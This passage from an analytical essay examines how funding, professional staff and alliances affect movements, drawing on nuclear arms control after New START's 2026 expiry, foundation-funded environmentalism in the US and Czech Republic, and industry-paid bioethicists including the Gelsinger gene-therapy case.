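Defenders of arms control point out that the feared nuclear war never happened. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, credits more than five decades of diplomacy with avoiding a nuclear catastrophe. Diplomacy may have helped, but fear and luck may have too, and one Cold War is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

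The figures on warheads are more reliable. The center estimates that the global arsenal has shrunk by more than 80 percent since its Cold War peak. Mian and colleagues counted about 10,000 warheads in service or reserve worldwide as of 2021, plus several thousand waiting to be dismantled. The American stockpile fell from over 30,000 to 3,748 by September 2023.

Most of these cuts came after the politics had changed. The total began to drop sharply only in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles. Another treaty, START I, followed in 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union collapsed. Arms controllers had not brought Gorbachev to power, but they had spent decades working out how to count missiles and check for cheating, so negotiators had much less to invent.

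Soviet specialists may also have prevented a race in missile defenses. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes a committee of Soviet scientists that studied Reagan's planned missile shield. The committee advised against copying the shield and recommended much cheaper ways to defeat it. It also contacted scientists in the United States. The cheaper choice was also in the Soviet Union's interest, so we again can't separate expert influence from self-interest.

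The agreements have not lasted. The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001, and the treaty on medium-range missiles ended in 2019.

### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and there is now no legally binding limit on these weapons.

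President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that President Trump called the offer a "good idea" but that Washington never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that an American official told an audience in Washington he knew of no informal agreement. By July Moscow was treating the American silence as a refusal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

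On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused to negotiate cuts while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

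*The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) gives recent figures for the three countries. The first column shows the number of stockpiled warheads, and the second shows the number of deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

| | Warheads | Missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 3,748 (September 2023) | 659 (September 2022) |
| **Russia** | about 4,600 | 540 (September 2022) |
| **China** | more than 600 | about 490 (2025) |

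The American and Russian launcher figures are old because the two countries stopped exchanging them. Both countries could add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double. It considers an increase on that scale very unlikely but smaller ones possible.

Lewis, an arms-control specialist, proposes that all three presidents pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three countries are already under that number, and satellites could count the missiles and bombers, so no country would have to scrap weapons or admit inspectors. Lewis concedes that the pledge would not limit warheads, and wants it mainly to buy time for talks. This is a much smaller aim than arms controllers had in 1991. The pledge would also restrict Russia less than Moscow's own conditional offer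 to keep to New START's limits, which cover warheads too, but it would include China.

### Learning for some, drift for others

Whether the arms controllers lowered their aims depends on the person. Schelling did not lower his. He had wanted to prevent nuclear war and doubted, perhaps wrongly, that abolition was a good way to do it. In 2009, in his late eighties and with no government job to protect, he still argued that a world without nuclear weapons would be dangerous. Many countries would know how to rebuild them, and in a crisis each would want to finish first, which was the same problem as with the bombers.

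Other scientists accepted arms control only as a temporary step toward disarmament. Some of them may have changed their minds, but selection can explain much of the shift toward lower aims even if few did. Officials had little use for advice on abolishing an arsenal, so the posts and contracts went to people who could advise on how to arrange one.

Holding office may also have restrained people. In 2007 four prominent insiders who had left government, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, publicly called for a world free of nuclear weapons. They said that the spread of nuclear weapons and the threat of terrorism had made relying on these weapons more dangerous. That is a good reason, but the call was also easier to make once they no longer had to defend a government's policy.

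The community's aims drifted most clearly at the end of the Cold War, when abolition looked more possible than it had since 1946. According to Mian and colleagues, public fear faded, many activist scientists turned to other things, and new members of Congress had other concerns. Nuclear policy passed mainly to strategists, lobbyists and politicians whose districts had weapons laboratories or bases, which left few people to press for the next step toward abolition.

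In 2020 Mian, Prager and von Hippel helped found a coalition of physicists to work on arms control again. Its stated ultimate aim is still to eliminate the nuclear threat. It first campaigned to extend New START and to stop Congress from spending $10 million on preparing for nuclear tests.

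## What do donors and professional staff change? Environmentalism

Most of the Cold War arms controllers worked for the government or for institutions it funded. American environmental groups have been funded mainly by dues, gifts and foundation grants, so their history is better evidence of how private money affects a movement. The richest groups have large professional staffs and seldom protest. Critics conclude that money and staff made them moderate, but donors may prefer groups that were already moderate.

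The two explanations can produce the same figures. If a foundation supports ten groups and none of them protests, its money may have led militant groups to stop protesting, or the foundation may have picked groups that never wanted to protest. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know how the groups behaved before they got the money.

### The Sierra Club and David Brower

For decades after its founding in California in 1892, the Sierra Club was mainly a hiking club whose volunteer leaders settled disputes with federal park and forest officials by compromise. That changed in the 1950s, when the government planned two dams inside Dinosaur National Monument, on the border of Colorado and Utah. David Brower, the club's first paid executive director, led a public campaign against them. Young (2008), in *From Conservation to Environment*, traces a new kind of environmentalism to this fight.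 In Young's account, it confronted officials and appealed to the public's emotions. Congress dropped the two dams in 1956. In return, the conservationists accepted another dam, at Glen Canyon in Arizona, and later regretted it.

The club's best-known employee made it more confrontational. In 1966 it ran newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon, and the tax authorities revoked its charitable status. Donors could no longer deduct their gifts, but the club's membership kept growing.

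Brower's volunteer board was more cautious. Directors objected to his spending and to his acting without their approval. They also disagreed about a nuclear power plant at Diablo Canyon, which a majority had accepted to save a stretch of coastal dunes. Brower's allies lost the board election in 1969 and he resigned. He then founded Friends of the Earth, which he left in 1986 after a long fight with its board. The Sierra Club's volunteers had held back a paid official, the reverse of Robert Michels's expectation that such officials would hold back a movement's members.

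### Lawyers, lobbyists and their critics

Americans founded environmental groups at a rapidly growing rate after 1965, which peaked in 1970. *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006) describes many of the new groups as professional from the start. These groups employed full-time scientists, lawyers and lobbyists, and most of their members did little more than send money.

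The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began in 1967, when scientists on Long Island and a local lawyer went to court over the spraying of the insecticide DDT. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) followed in 1970. The Ford Foundation brought together a group of recent Yale law graduates and some established New York lawyers, and paid for much of their early work. Neither EDF nor NRDC had a militant past. In NRDC's case, the foundation helped create a moderate organization rather than taming a radical one or choosing among existing groups.

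Congress passed more than thirty major environmental laws in the 1970s, often with support from both parties. The new professionals probably had little to do with the Clean Air Act, because most of their groups were new or did not yet exist when it passed in 1970. Around 20 million people had taken part in the first Earth Day that April. The professionals' later contribution is clearer. They sued to have the laws enforced, and in the 1980s they helped defend them against the Reagan administration. They also recruited hundreds of thousands of new supporters through mass mailings about Reagan's plans.

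By then the heads of the largest groups were meeting regularly as the "Group of Ten", and some activists thought they had become too comfortable in Washington. Dave Foreman had lobbied for one of the large groups, the Wilderness Society. He was disgusted when a federal review of 62 million acres of wild forest recommended protecting only about a quarter of it. In 1980 he helped found Earth First!, whose slogan was "No compromise in defense of Mother Earth". In 1981 its members unrolled a long strip of black plastic down the face of Glen Canyon Dam to look like a crack. Later some activists blocked logging roads and drove metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to cut.

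Activists in poor neighborhoods had a different complaint. In 1990 two coalitions wrote open letters to the large environmental groups. One letter, from the Southwest Organizing Project in New Mexico, had more than a hundred signatures. The writers, who were not asking for more militant tactics, charged that the groups employed very few people of color and ignored communities beside waste dumps and polluting factories. They thought a narrow circle of staff and donors had decided what counted as an environmental problem.

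### What foundations paid for

The sociologist Craig Jenkins, who had studied the funding of the civil rights movement, later turned to environmental grants. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) combined records of grants made between 1961 and 2000 with a list of the environmental groups active in those years. Foundations favored groups that avoided protest, as well as older groups, those in the Northeast, and those with conventional ideas about conservation. The top 20 recipients received more than half of the grants.

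The 1990 letters seem to have had only a modest effect on donors. Ramirez, Baptista and colleagues report from the same research, which covered 494 foundations, that grassroots groups working on pollution in poor and minority communities received 3.7 percent of environmental grants in 2000, up from less than 1 percent in earlier decades. According to Truthout's *Why the Environmental Movement Is Not Winning*, a later report by Sarah Hansen, who had run an association of environmental funders, found that groups with annual budgets above $5 million were 2 percent of the total but received over half of all grants and donations.

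Foundations seem to have channelled environmentalism much as earlier donors had channelled the civil rights movement. But these figures cannot show that any group gave up protest to get a grant. Large, old groups also have staff who can write proposals and account for the money, so some foundations may have preferred them for convenience rather than for their politics.

### Staff and volunteers in North Carolina

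If professional staff make groups timid, groups with staff should use fewer aggressive tactics than groups without. Andrews and Edwards, in *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*, tested this in North Carolina, partly because the state was near the middle of American states on environmental policy. They listed 738 groups and interviewed representatives of a random sample in 2002 and 2003, with a response rate of 59 percent. About 42 percent of the groups had no paid staff, 31 percent used both staff and volunteers, and 27 percent used only staff.

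The researchers asked what each group had done in the past year and scored the answers from 0 (none of the listed activities) to 1 (all of them). These are the averages:

| | Volunteers only | Staff and volunteers | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State lobbying** | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| **National lobbying** | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| **Party and election work** | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Boycotts and direct action** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

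Groups with staff lobbied more and did less work for political parties. Tax law probably explains part of the difference in party work, because nearly all the staffed groups had a nonprofit status that restricts it, compared with only 62 percent of the volunteer groups.

Andrews and Edwards found no statistically significant differences in direct action, and conclude that volunteer groups were no more likely to use confrontational tactics. But the volunteer groups' average was twice that of the groups run entirely by staff, and so few groups of any kind used these tactics that the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

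The survey also suggests that groups can combine protest with lobbying. Only 15 groups had used disruptive tactics such as blocking roads, and they lobbied state officials about twice as much as the groups that never protested. They also rated their own influence higher, though groups may be poor judges of that. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether hiring staff changed anything. A cautious group might have hired staff because it already wanted to lobby.

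### A power plant in the Czech Republic

The Czech Republic is a better comparison because two similar groups there raised money in different ways. Western foundations and governments paid for much of Czech environmentalism after Communism fell in 1989. Several scholars argued that this money had turned activists into moderate professionals who wrote grant applications. Císař (2010) tested the claim in *Externally sponsored contention*, using news agency reports of 1,043 protests from five years between 1993 and 2005.

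Environmentalists organized almost a quarter of the protests and 16 percent of all street demonstrations, as many demonstrations as the radical left and four times as many as the trade unions. Yet almost three quarters of the 41 environmental groups in a separate survey received foundation money, and the same share collected no regular contributions from individuals. Dependence on grants did not stop the movement from protesting. But environmental protest fell after 2000, when European Union money was becoming more important, so the figures do not rule out that funding later made the movement less willing to protest.

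Císař then compared two groups that opposed the Temelín nuclear power plant. One, the Rainbow Movement, relied on grants, many from abroad. It held yearly blockades at the construction site from 1993 to 1997, then turned to lobbying when a more sympathetic government took office. In 1999 the cabinet approved finishing the plant by only 11 votes to 8.

Greenpeace's Czech office had also campaigned against Temelín in the early 1990s. After running into serious financial trouble, it adopted a plan in 1998 to support itself from individual donations. Most Czechs wanted the plant finished, and the office feared that opposing it would put off donors. Although Greenpeace's international headquarters pressed it to join the fight, the office stayed out and campaigned for whales instead. By 2002 it had enough individual donors to support itself.

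This is the best evidence here that money can change what a group does, because the same office behaved differently before and after it changed its funding. Its director at the time also cited fear of controversy as a reason. But this is only one office, and it might have dropped a losing campaign anyway. The case also complicates the usual advice to replace large donors with many small ones, because a group that depends on the public has a reason to avoid unpopular causes. The Sierra Club, however, had gained members by being combative when its cause was popular.

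The two groups also fit the conditional view poorly. Greenpeace drifted from its aim even as it became financially independent, and the Rainbow Movement kept its aim while it depended on donors. The view can still hold if the effect of funding depends on whether the people paying have a stake in the dispute. Foreign foundations had little to lose if Czechs disliked the campaign against Temelín, while Greenpeace was asking Czechs for money.

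### Protest and federal law

If money makes groups more moderate, the movement may lose influence over legislation, because protest appears to have done more than lobbying to get environmental laws passed. The sociologist Jon Agnone compared the two using federal environmental laws and newspaper reports of protest from 1960 to 1998. According to a Grist article on his 2007 results, each protest raised the likelihood of a favorable law by 1.2 percent, and a moderate amount of protest raised the yearly rate of such laws by 9.5 percent. Lobbying and similar work had limited impact. Protest had more effect when public opinion was also favorable.

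The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes an earlier version of the research, which counted 406 laws between 1960 and 1994, or nearly 12 a year. At that rate, a 9.5 percent increase would mean about one extra law a year. That would be a real achievement, but many federal laws are minor, and one important law can matter more than several of them.

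The article in Grist concludes that protest is environmentalists' main source of power and that their $150 million a year of professional climate work would have no measurable influence. That conclusion is too strong, because people may protest most when Congress is already interested, and counting new laws leaves out the work of enforcing and defending old ones.

Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy studied 1961 to 1990 and separated congressional hearings, where lawmakers take up a problem, from the passage of laws. They found that the movement helped to bring about hearings, and that more hearings were followed by more laws. Neither protest nor insider work alone directly increased the number of laws, but high levels of both together did. The version they published in 2010, *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy*, emphasized the growth of national organizations.

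These studies concern what protest and lobbying achieve, so they can't show whether donors reduced protest. They do suggest that if donors paid only for lobbying, the lobbyists might be less effective without protesters outside. Researchers have also tested this possibility in experiments on radical flanks.

### The climate bill of 2010

Environmental professionals had a model for passing a climate law. In 1986 Fred Krupp, the new head of EDF, called for less "reactive opposition" to business and more cooperation. EDF then worked with the first President Bush's White House on acid rain, which comes mainly from power plant emissions. Their system, now called cap and trade, limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to pollute, so that the companies that could cut emissions most cheaply would cut the most. Congress adopted it in 1990, and emissions fell further and at lower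 cost than expected.

In 2007 EDF, NRDC and a few other groups joined more than two dozen large companies in a coalition called USCAP to draft a similar law for greenhouse gases. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212. The bill never came to a vote in the Senate, where it would have needed 60 votes, and the Democratic leaders gave up on it in July 2010.

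In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blames much of this failure on the insider strategy. She thinks the environmental groups had put themselves in a weak bargaining position. A company could negotiate a favorable bill inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had staked everything on a deal, so they kept conceding. Donors also paid for field organizers and television advertisements, but these promoted vague slogans about jobs and energy and did not explain the bill. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

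Skocpol compares this with the health insurance law that Congress passed in March 2010. Its supporters included Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that spent $47 million over two years and organized in dozens of states. Congress dropped the public insurance plan that the coalition wanted. The coalition accepted this and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill after they lost a crucial Senate seat that January. Climate campaigners had spent much more, but had no comparable network to keep up the pressure when their negotiations failed.

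Many Washington environmentalists blamed the recession or President Obama instead. Skocpol answers that the health law passed during the same recession, and that the White House had worked hard for the climate bill in the House. It is harder to dismiss the explanation that health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, while opposition from coal- and oil-state senators made that impossible for the climate bill. In the House, 44 Democrats had voted against the climate bill, and it passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. A national network might have won over some wavering Democrats, but it probably could not have secured 60 votes in the Senate.

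The comparison therefore shows that the insiders had prepared badly for failure, not that a different strategy would have passed the bill. The insiders expected friendly companies to deliver Republican votes and had little else to try when those votes didn't come.

Donors drew opposite lessons. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* describes some who wanted to build a progressive movement and defeat Republicans at the polls, and others who wanted to make climate less political. Jonathan Pershing of the Hewlett Foundation, who was in the second group, pointed out that no major American environmental law had passed without support from both parties. In 2022 Democrats passed a very large package of clean energy subsidies without any Republican votes, but Republicans repealed or shortened many of the subsidies in 2025.

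### Drift through alliances

A movement can also change its aims to please its allies. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, studied how environmentalism became one of the most partisan issues in American politics and drew lessons for people who want to regulate AI. In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he argues that the partisanship was avoidable. In the 1980s, both parties had supporters of environmental protection. Climate scientists and activists then allied themselves with Democrats such as Al Gore and neglected Republicans who might have listened.

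Two defeats made the division worse by giving Republicans unpopular policies to campaign against. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax that exempted favored industries and did not specifically target greenhouse gases. In 1997 it negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, although the Senate had voted unanimously against that kind of agreement.

Environmental groups also began to support their allies' positions on unrelated issues. Heninger calls this "mission creep" and argues that it narrows a group's support, because more people agree with it about the environment alone than about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, partisanship brought environmentalists neither more public support nor more major laws. Heninger's main advice to AI safety advocates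 is to make allies in both parties and avoid taking public positions on other issues.

The Sierra Club has become the standard example of mission creep. *Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* (Fahrenthold and Brown, 2025) reported that the club's leaders took up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigration during President Trump's first term. One director objected to a 2019 budget that assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time employees to equity work and two to defending the Arctic wildlife refuge, though most of the 108 were existing staff with changed duties. The number of casual supporters fell about 60 percent from its 2019 peak, and dues-paying membership fell 27 percent after the start of 2021. The club's leaders stand by the broader agenda.

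*What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, blames the staff. It argues that people willing to work for low pay at a campaign group tend to be younger and further left than its founders, and push one another toward stronger positions. If so, hiring professionals can make a group more radical. But some supporters may have left because Trump was out of office, and the membership figures alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

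The 1990 letters show why mission creep can be hard to identify. Critics then said that the large groups defined the environment too narrowly, and some of the later work on race responded to them. Pollution in a poor neighborhood is clearly an environmental problem, while a position on immigration needs more justification. One check is whether a group could justify the position to a supporter who cared only about the environment.

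### The part played by fossil fuel companies

Heninger gives environmentalists' choices a lot of weight but agrees that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more of the blame. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the argument, says that environmentalists' flawed bills and neglect of Republicans gave the companies an opportunity to ally with the party. The disagreement is about whether the companies would have formed that alliance anyway.

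Opposition began before the alliances of the 1990s. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes the Sagebrush Rebellion of 1979 to 1983, in which western economic interests fought federal restrictions on public land use. Reagan supported the rebels, but a Republican president signed the acid rain law in 1990, so the earlier fight had not made a complete split inevitable. Heninger also notes that only one conservative think tank was regularly promoting doubts about climate change in 1995, which suggests there was still time to find Republican allies.

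USCAP is a better test, because its members did much of what Heninger recommends. They courted companies and moderate Republicans for years, especially Senator John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills. McCain and the rest of the Senate's Republicans abandoned them. By then, conservative activists and well-funded advocacy groups could punish any Republican who cooperated. This is evidence that friendly relations aren't enough, but they might have worked twenty years earlier.

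Nobody knows exactly how much the companies spent. The Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021) reports that 74 percent of contributions to American groups that obstructed climate action between 2003 and 2018 came from unidentified sources. Heninger's other evidence is that environmentalism is less partisan in parts of Europe and East Asia. But many of those countries produce little oil, gas or coal, and Australia and Canada, which produce a lot, have also had bitter party fights over climate policy. Environmentalists probably made their opponents' work easier, but it seems much less likely that better alliances alone would have prevented the split.

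### Finding out what grants change

The American evidence suggests more strongly that donors chose moderate groups than that they made radical groups moderate. Foundations gave most to groups that did not protest, and several of those groups had been professional from the beginning. Brower and Foreman both became militant while working for large organizations, or soon afterwards, so the evidence does not support the idea that paid staff are naturally cautious.

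To find out whether grants also change the groups that receive them, researchers would need to follow the same groups for years. *Elitism, Pluralism or Resource Dependency*, a study of California foundations, called for such long-term research. Foundations' files on rejected applications would be especially useful, because researchers could use them to compare groups that narrowly won a large grant with groups that narrowly missed one. They could count each group's protests, lawsuits and public criticisms for five years before and after the decision. If both sets behaved alike before the decision and only the winners became quieter afterward, the money probably changed them. If the winners were quieter all along, the foundation chose them for being quiet or for a related trait. The count would have to include groups that closed after they were turned down, because leaving them out would overstate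 how active the rejected groups were.

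## Can ethicists criticize those who pay them? Bioethicists in companies and hospitals

Hospital ethicists may have to question the conduct of the institution that employs them, which is usually their only employer. An environmental group that loses one foundation's grant, by contrast, can apply to another. Since the late 1990s, drug and biotechnology companies have also paid bioethicists for advice, often about the companies' own research.

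Other professions with this problem rely partly on codes of conduct. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities adopted one for hospital ethics consultants in 2014, and it tells them to manage their conflicts of interest. The dispute is whether any code can protect ethicists' judgment when the organization they judge also pays them.

### What each payer can withhold

Geron, a California company, paid for research that isolated human embryonic stem cells and set up an ethics board in 1998. Karen Lebacqz, who had served on the commission behind the Belmont principles, led the board. The board concluded that the research could be ethical if scientists treated embryos with respect. But according to Salon's *Bioethics comes of age* (2000), two prominent bioethicists, George Annas and Arthur Caplan, complained that the board had not drafted its statement until the research was finished.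 A company can keep its ethicists from commenting until it is too late to change the project.

*Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (Brian, 2012), a dissertation based on interviews, reports that Michael West, chief executive of the small stem cell company Advanced Cell Technology, wanted its ethics board to be able to veto research. His lawyers told him this would breach his duty to shareholders, so he instead gave the members "the power of the pen", the right to publicly denounce the company as long as they kept its technical secrets. Members could claim only $200 a day, and several took nothing.

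For a while this seems to have worked. The members fought the company's lawyers over the consent form for egg donors, and West says he delayed research for 18 months while they designed the consent process. One member, Glenn McGee, resigned in October 2000, complaining in a letter he posted online the next year that the company had not told him about its animal cloning and had ignored the board's work. His colleagues replied that he had never attended a meeting. Although the members did not need the company's money, they relied on the company for information about its research. After the management changed and money ran short, the board met less often and usually learned of experiments only when the results were about to appear in print.

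Individual consultants who criticize a client can lose their next contract. Brian describes a small survey in which 21 ethicists who advised biotechnology companies charged an average of $150 an hour. A third of them did not know how their clients had used the advice. Some members of company ethics panels reportedly earned up to $100,000 a year in stock, according to Christianity Today's *Wanna Buy a Bioethicist?* Advisers who hold stock have an extra reason to keep quiet, because public criticism could lower its value.

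Companies also fund bioethics centers and can withdraw the money. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, recalls helping to edit a special issue on Prozac for the Hastings Center's journal. In one article, David Healy accused the makers of antidepressants of selling illnesses to sell drugs. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, then withdrew its yearly gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, the largest the center received from any company. In November 2000, Healy gave a lecture in Toronto that mentioned his worries about Prozac and suicide. The mental health center that had hired him, which had received $1.5 million from Lilly, soon canceled his appointment. It denied that Lilly was involved, and Elliott admits that nobody can know.

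Hospitals can withhold an ethicist's salary or stop asking for the ethicist's advice. Jon Hendrix, a consultant interviewed in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, said some hospitals hire someone they know will agree with them. He charges two hospital systems a flat fee, paid by a hospital foundation, and feels free to disagree with them.

Elliott had a worse experience on a psychiatric hospital's research review board. The board was approving trials that gave placebos to severely ill patients, although effective drugs existed. Many members ran such trials or worked under people who did. Elliott and a few others kept objecting, and administrators eventually dissolved the board and appointed new members. The administrators may have wanted to end the quarrel rather than punish the critics.

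### Elliott's argument

Elliott thinks companies pay ethicists mainly for legitimacy. A troubling headline does less damage if the company can say it consulted a team of ethics experts. He writes that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". Companies also fund bioethics articles. *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (Elliott, 2005) mentions that Lilly funded an article on recruiting homeless people for research and that antidepressant makers funded one on placebo trials.

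Thomas Donaldson, who taught business ethics at the Wharton School, compared ethicists to auditors, who are paid by their clients but stay honest because they need a reputation for integrity. Elliott answered that another accountant can detect a false audit, but nobody can reliably tell whether an ethicist changed their mind for good reasons or for money. Reputation turned out to be a weak safeguard even among auditors. The energy company Enron went bankrupt within three months of Elliott's article. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts for years.

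However, Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, points out that a company can read the bioethics literature and hire someone who already agrees with the company, without corrupting anyone. The adviser gives an honest opinion and may never learn why the company chose them. Rasmussen is unsure that this is wrong, since a company that hired only its opponents might get nothing but arguments. The board at Advanced Cell Technology consisted of people who accepted embryo research in principle, and one member said they had not wanted to argue about whether scientists could use embryos at all. A code that forbids ethicists to sell their opinions cannot prevent companies from choosing advisers this way.

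Another of Elliott's points is weaker. Elliott (2013) notes in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists* that drug companies paid $19.8 billion in federal penalties over twenty years, and that the penalties rose sharply in the mid-2000s, after prominent bioethicists had begun working with the companies. But the offenses included bribes and kickbacks to doctors, and Geron and Advanced Cell Technology had not asked their boards about those.

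### The reply, and the task force of 2002

Industry pays for more biomedical research in the United States than the government does, so bioethicists who refuse all contact with companies leave many decisions to company scientists and executives. Caplan, who directed the University of Pennsylvania's bioethics center and advised several companies, argued that ethicists learn more from inside companies. He was willing to advise a company privately, but if it wanted to use his name, he demanded the right to discuss and publish what he heard.

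Laurie Zoloth, a member of Geron's board, said that "all money comes from somewhere", including university and hospital salaries. She recommended that ethicists work in groups and disclose their clients. Annas advised companies without pay, which protects an adviser's independence but may make the advice easier to ignore. Brian says that no bioethicist has refused a seat on a national commission to protest abuses in federally funded research.

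Two professional societies convened a task force to write guidelines. Its ten members, including Caplan and Zoloth, published *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002). According to Brian, they assumed from the start that companies should be encouraged to seek ethics advice, then listed risks to advisers' independence and ways to manage them. They accepted that advisers could be paid, on the grounds that rich companies had no claim to free help, and did not call any activity unacceptable. Health Law Blog's *Not-So-Public Relations* (2003) quotes Elliott's complaint that the task force also endorsed advertising by private consultants. The two societies did not endorse the task force's conclusions.

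Youngner and Arnold (2002), in *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, called the guidelines a "how to" manual for a new guild. Eight of the guidelines' ten authors disclosed that they had worked as company consultants, but they did not name the companies or say how much they had earned. The omission was embarrassing because disclosure is one of the main safeguards that defenders of such work propose. When the consumer group CSPI urged more than 125 bioethics organizations and journals to disclose their ties to companies, most ignored it, according to PR Watch's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll*. Practice has since improved in places. Caplan later founded an ethics division at New York University, and in its *Division of Medical Ethics Disclosure Policy*, NYU Langone Health promises to name the company and describe the nature of each relationship.

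### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The most severe form usually kills in infancy. In 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial tested safety, so the researchers did not expect volunteers to benefit. On September 13 he received the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

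The researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns. Caplan advised them to choose people who could consent, because babies cannot and their parents might be too grief-stricken to decide well. Another reason, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, was that doctors might not recognize side effects in a child who was already dying. A federal committee approved the trial 12 to 1, with 4 abstentions, though some members questioned exposing mildly ill people to the risk.

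Gelsinger's father sued the university, the researchers and Caplan, who became the first prominent bioethicist to be sued over his advice. Henry Miller, a former drug regulator, thought a dangerous treatment should go first to patients with the least to lose. But Annas considered the advice good, and Paul Root Wolpe, who worked at Caplan's center, said that using infants would probably have broken federal rules. Caplan said he had given the advice in "informal, in-the-hall chats". Annas, a friend of his, did not believe that such a famous ethicist could expect researchers to take his opinion lightly. The family settled in November 2000, and Caplan was dropped from the case.

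There is no sign that money influenced Caplan's advice, and many people in the field agreed with it. But his faculty post was in a department chaired by James Wilson, the scientist whose work had made the trial possible. Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Genovo gave Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year, and Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of the company.

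The university had examined this conflict in 1995. It let Wilson keep his shares but took away their voting rights and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. The consent form included one sentence disclosing to volunteers that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in the trial's success. The university had therefore managed and disclosed the conflict, much as defenders of company consulting recommend.

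Serious failures were discovered after Gelsinger's death. His liver had not been working well enough on the day he was dosed for him to qualify for the trial. The researchers had not promptly told regulators about severe liver reactions in earlier volunteers, and they had not told volunteers that monkeys had died after much larger doses. Wilson denied that money had affected any clinical decision. Researchers with nothing to gain financially also break rules, so the case cannot show that the shares caused the failures.

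It is better evidence of how researchers can use ethics advice to defend their decisions. Wilson later said the decision to enroll adults had relied partly on recommendations from the university's bioethicists. Caplan's advice was about whom to enroll, and following it did not make the rest of the trial safe.

### What researchers have measured

In 2008, Sharp and colleagues tried to measure industry's influence on bioethics by reviewing 15 years of articles in the field's major journals. Only 5 of 460 research reports acknowledged industry funding, and the study found no evidence that companies had co-opted the field. Brian and other critics replied that the study relied on voluntary disclosure and covered only empirical research, about 5 percent of published bioethics. Companies that wanted support would be more likely to pay for arguments about what is right than for empirical research.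 Counting funded articles also cannot show whether the funding changed their conclusions.

There is better data on company funding in drug trials. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, found that company-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favorable conclusions. Standard checks of the studies' quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors can influence a trial by choosing the dose or comparison drug, but these choices have no exact equivalent in an ethics essay. The finding makes bias in company-funded bioethics more plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

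Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the added exaggeration. The advisers were strangers playing a short game, so professionals with reputations to protect might behave better.

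Evidence about retaliation is even weaker. Healy's lost job and Elliott's dissolved review board suggest that critics can lose their positions, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether it keeps other ethicists quiet.

### An ethicist's authority

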